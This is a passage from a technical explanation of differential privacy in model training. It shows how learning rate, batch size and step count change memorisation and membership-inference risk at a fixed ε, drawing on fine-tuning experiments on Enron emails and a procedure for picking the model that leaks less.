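The techniques for raising accuracy leave the proven bound on leakage unchanged, but actual leakage can still vary below that bound. The gap between training and validation accuracy in De and colleagues' first table is a crude sign of that variation. Moving from batches of 256 to 4,096 raised validation accuracy by 3.7 points and widened the gap from 1.6 to 3.4 points. Augmented copies raised accuracy by another 7.2 points and cut the gap to 1.0. Better accuracy therefore does not have to come with more overfitting, although an average gap is weak evidence about exposed records.

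Hu and colleagues measured memorisation directly. In their experiment with invented authors, leakage at the same ε differed widely between settings. They also fine-tuned GPT-2 on 33,508 Enron emails and measured how strongly it memorised 13 secret strings, mostly names and contact details. They scored each secret by dividing its length by the length of the shortest prompt that could make the model produce it, so a higher score means stronger memorisation.

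Memorisation rose with the learning rate, the number of steps and the batch size, as it did with the invented authors. For the smaller GPT-2 at ε = 4, the regression coefficients were 0.51, 0.37 and 0.13 respectively. Doubling the batch and halving the steps, which keeps computation constant, therefore reduced memorisation. Lowering the learning rate while increasing computation also reduced it.

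These are the settings that developers raise to improve accuracy, and Hu and colleagues conclude that the changes that improve accuracy often weaken privacy. But among the models that passed their quality threshold, memorisation and quality were almost uncorrelated (−0.05), so a developer can often find a model that leaks less and is nearly as good.

Two features of the experiment limit what it implies about ε. The guarantee covers one email, but each Enron secret appeared in 24 to 925 emails. Hu and colleagues also calculated ε for Poisson sampling but trained on shuffled batches. Neither explains why the models differed, because all of them had the same duplicates and the same sampling mismatch.

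Other work supports the finding by calculation rather than experiment. McKenna and colleagues fixed ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁸, varied the batch size, and computed the highest advantage a membership attacker could reach. This advantage changed substantially while the predicted loss stayed almost the same. Hu and colleagues also cite two earlier analyses in which, at a fixed ε, a higher sampling rate or more steps made worst-case attacks more successful.

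### Why the bound does not fix the leakage

In the linear picture, training on a record lowers its own loss by (ηT/n) · |g| · min(|g|, C). This formula doesn't include ε or the batch size, but it does include the learning rate η and the number of steps T, which had the largest effects on memorisation. Whether the model recites a phone number depends on the size of this shift in loss, as with the authors' genres.

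A membership attacker instead compares the shift with the noise, so the learning rate cancels and the ratio is q√T/σ, or equivalently √T/(n · σ/B). At a fixed number of steps, lowering the noise-batch ratio σ/B helps accuracy but raises the attacker's signal in the final model by the same factor. The next table applies this to the running example, with σ adjusted by the normal approximation to keep ε at about 6. The TPR is for an attacker who sees only the final model.

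| Average batch | σ | Noise-batch ratio | Shift / spread | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.70 | 0.0028 | 0.72 | 5% |
| **500** | **1.0** | **0.0020** | **1.00** | **9%** |
| 1,000 | 1.67 | 0.0017 | 1.20 | 13% |
| 5,000 | 7.7 | 0.0015 | 1.30 | 15% |

All four runs have the same proven limit of 15.5%, and the runs with larger batches come closer to it. With small batches, more of that limit comes from a few revealing steps, whose effects are mixed with those of all the other steps in the final model.

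A change of settings can therefore reduce memorisation while making membership easier to infer. If the running example used batches of 1,000 for 5,000 steps at ε = 6 and the same learning rate, the fall in a record's own loss would halve, but the ratio of shift to spread would rise from 1.0 to about 1.1. Which settings leak less depends on which attack the developer is worried about.

Even an attacker who sees every step can do better against one run than another with the same ε, because an (ε, δ) pair is only one point on a run's trade-off curve. Hu and colleagues compared runs of 150, 500 and 2,000 steps, all with ε = 4 at δ = 10⁻⁶. The longest run had the highest ε at larger δ and the lowest ε at smaller δ. *Your Privacy Depends on Others* (2026) gives two algorithms that both satisfy ε = 2 at δ = 0.08 but allow different attacker advantages. When two algorithms' curves cross, neither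 is safer against every attacker. *Beyond the Calibration Point* (2024) proposes choosing the one whose maximum excess risk over the other is smaller.

Reporting the whole curve would show these differences, but not the effect of the learning rate, which the curve doesn't include. Auditing didn't help Hu and colleagues much either. They planted canaries, estimated a lower bound on ε for each model from the canaries' losses, and found almost no correlation (−0.13) between that estimate and memorisation.

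### Choosing the model that leaks less

Hu and colleagues turned their regression into a procedure for choosing among models with the same ε:

1. Among settings with the same product of batch size, steps and learning rate, keep those with the lowest learning rate.
2. Among the remaining settings with the same computation, keep those with the largest batch.
3. Drop any setting that another one matches or undercuts on batch size, steps and learning rate.
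4. Of what is left, take the least accurate model that still meets the accuracy requirement.

The models the procedure picked had memorised much less than the most accurate ones, and it also worked at values of ε other than those used to develop it. It doesn't require measuring memorisation, which is useful when a developer doesn't know which secrets the data contain.

Meng and colleagues changed the training itself. Some services release the values inside a network, and deeper layers tend to reveal more about membership. Their method attacks each layer of a similar model trained on public data to find which layers leak most. In private training, it then shrinks those layers' share of each clipped gradient, while keeping the gradient's total length and the noise unchanged. At the same ε, this made attacks on the most exposed layer less successful and preserved accuracy. The method assumes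 that the public and private data leak through the same layers. If they don't, the extra protection goes to the wrong layers, although the proven ε still holds.
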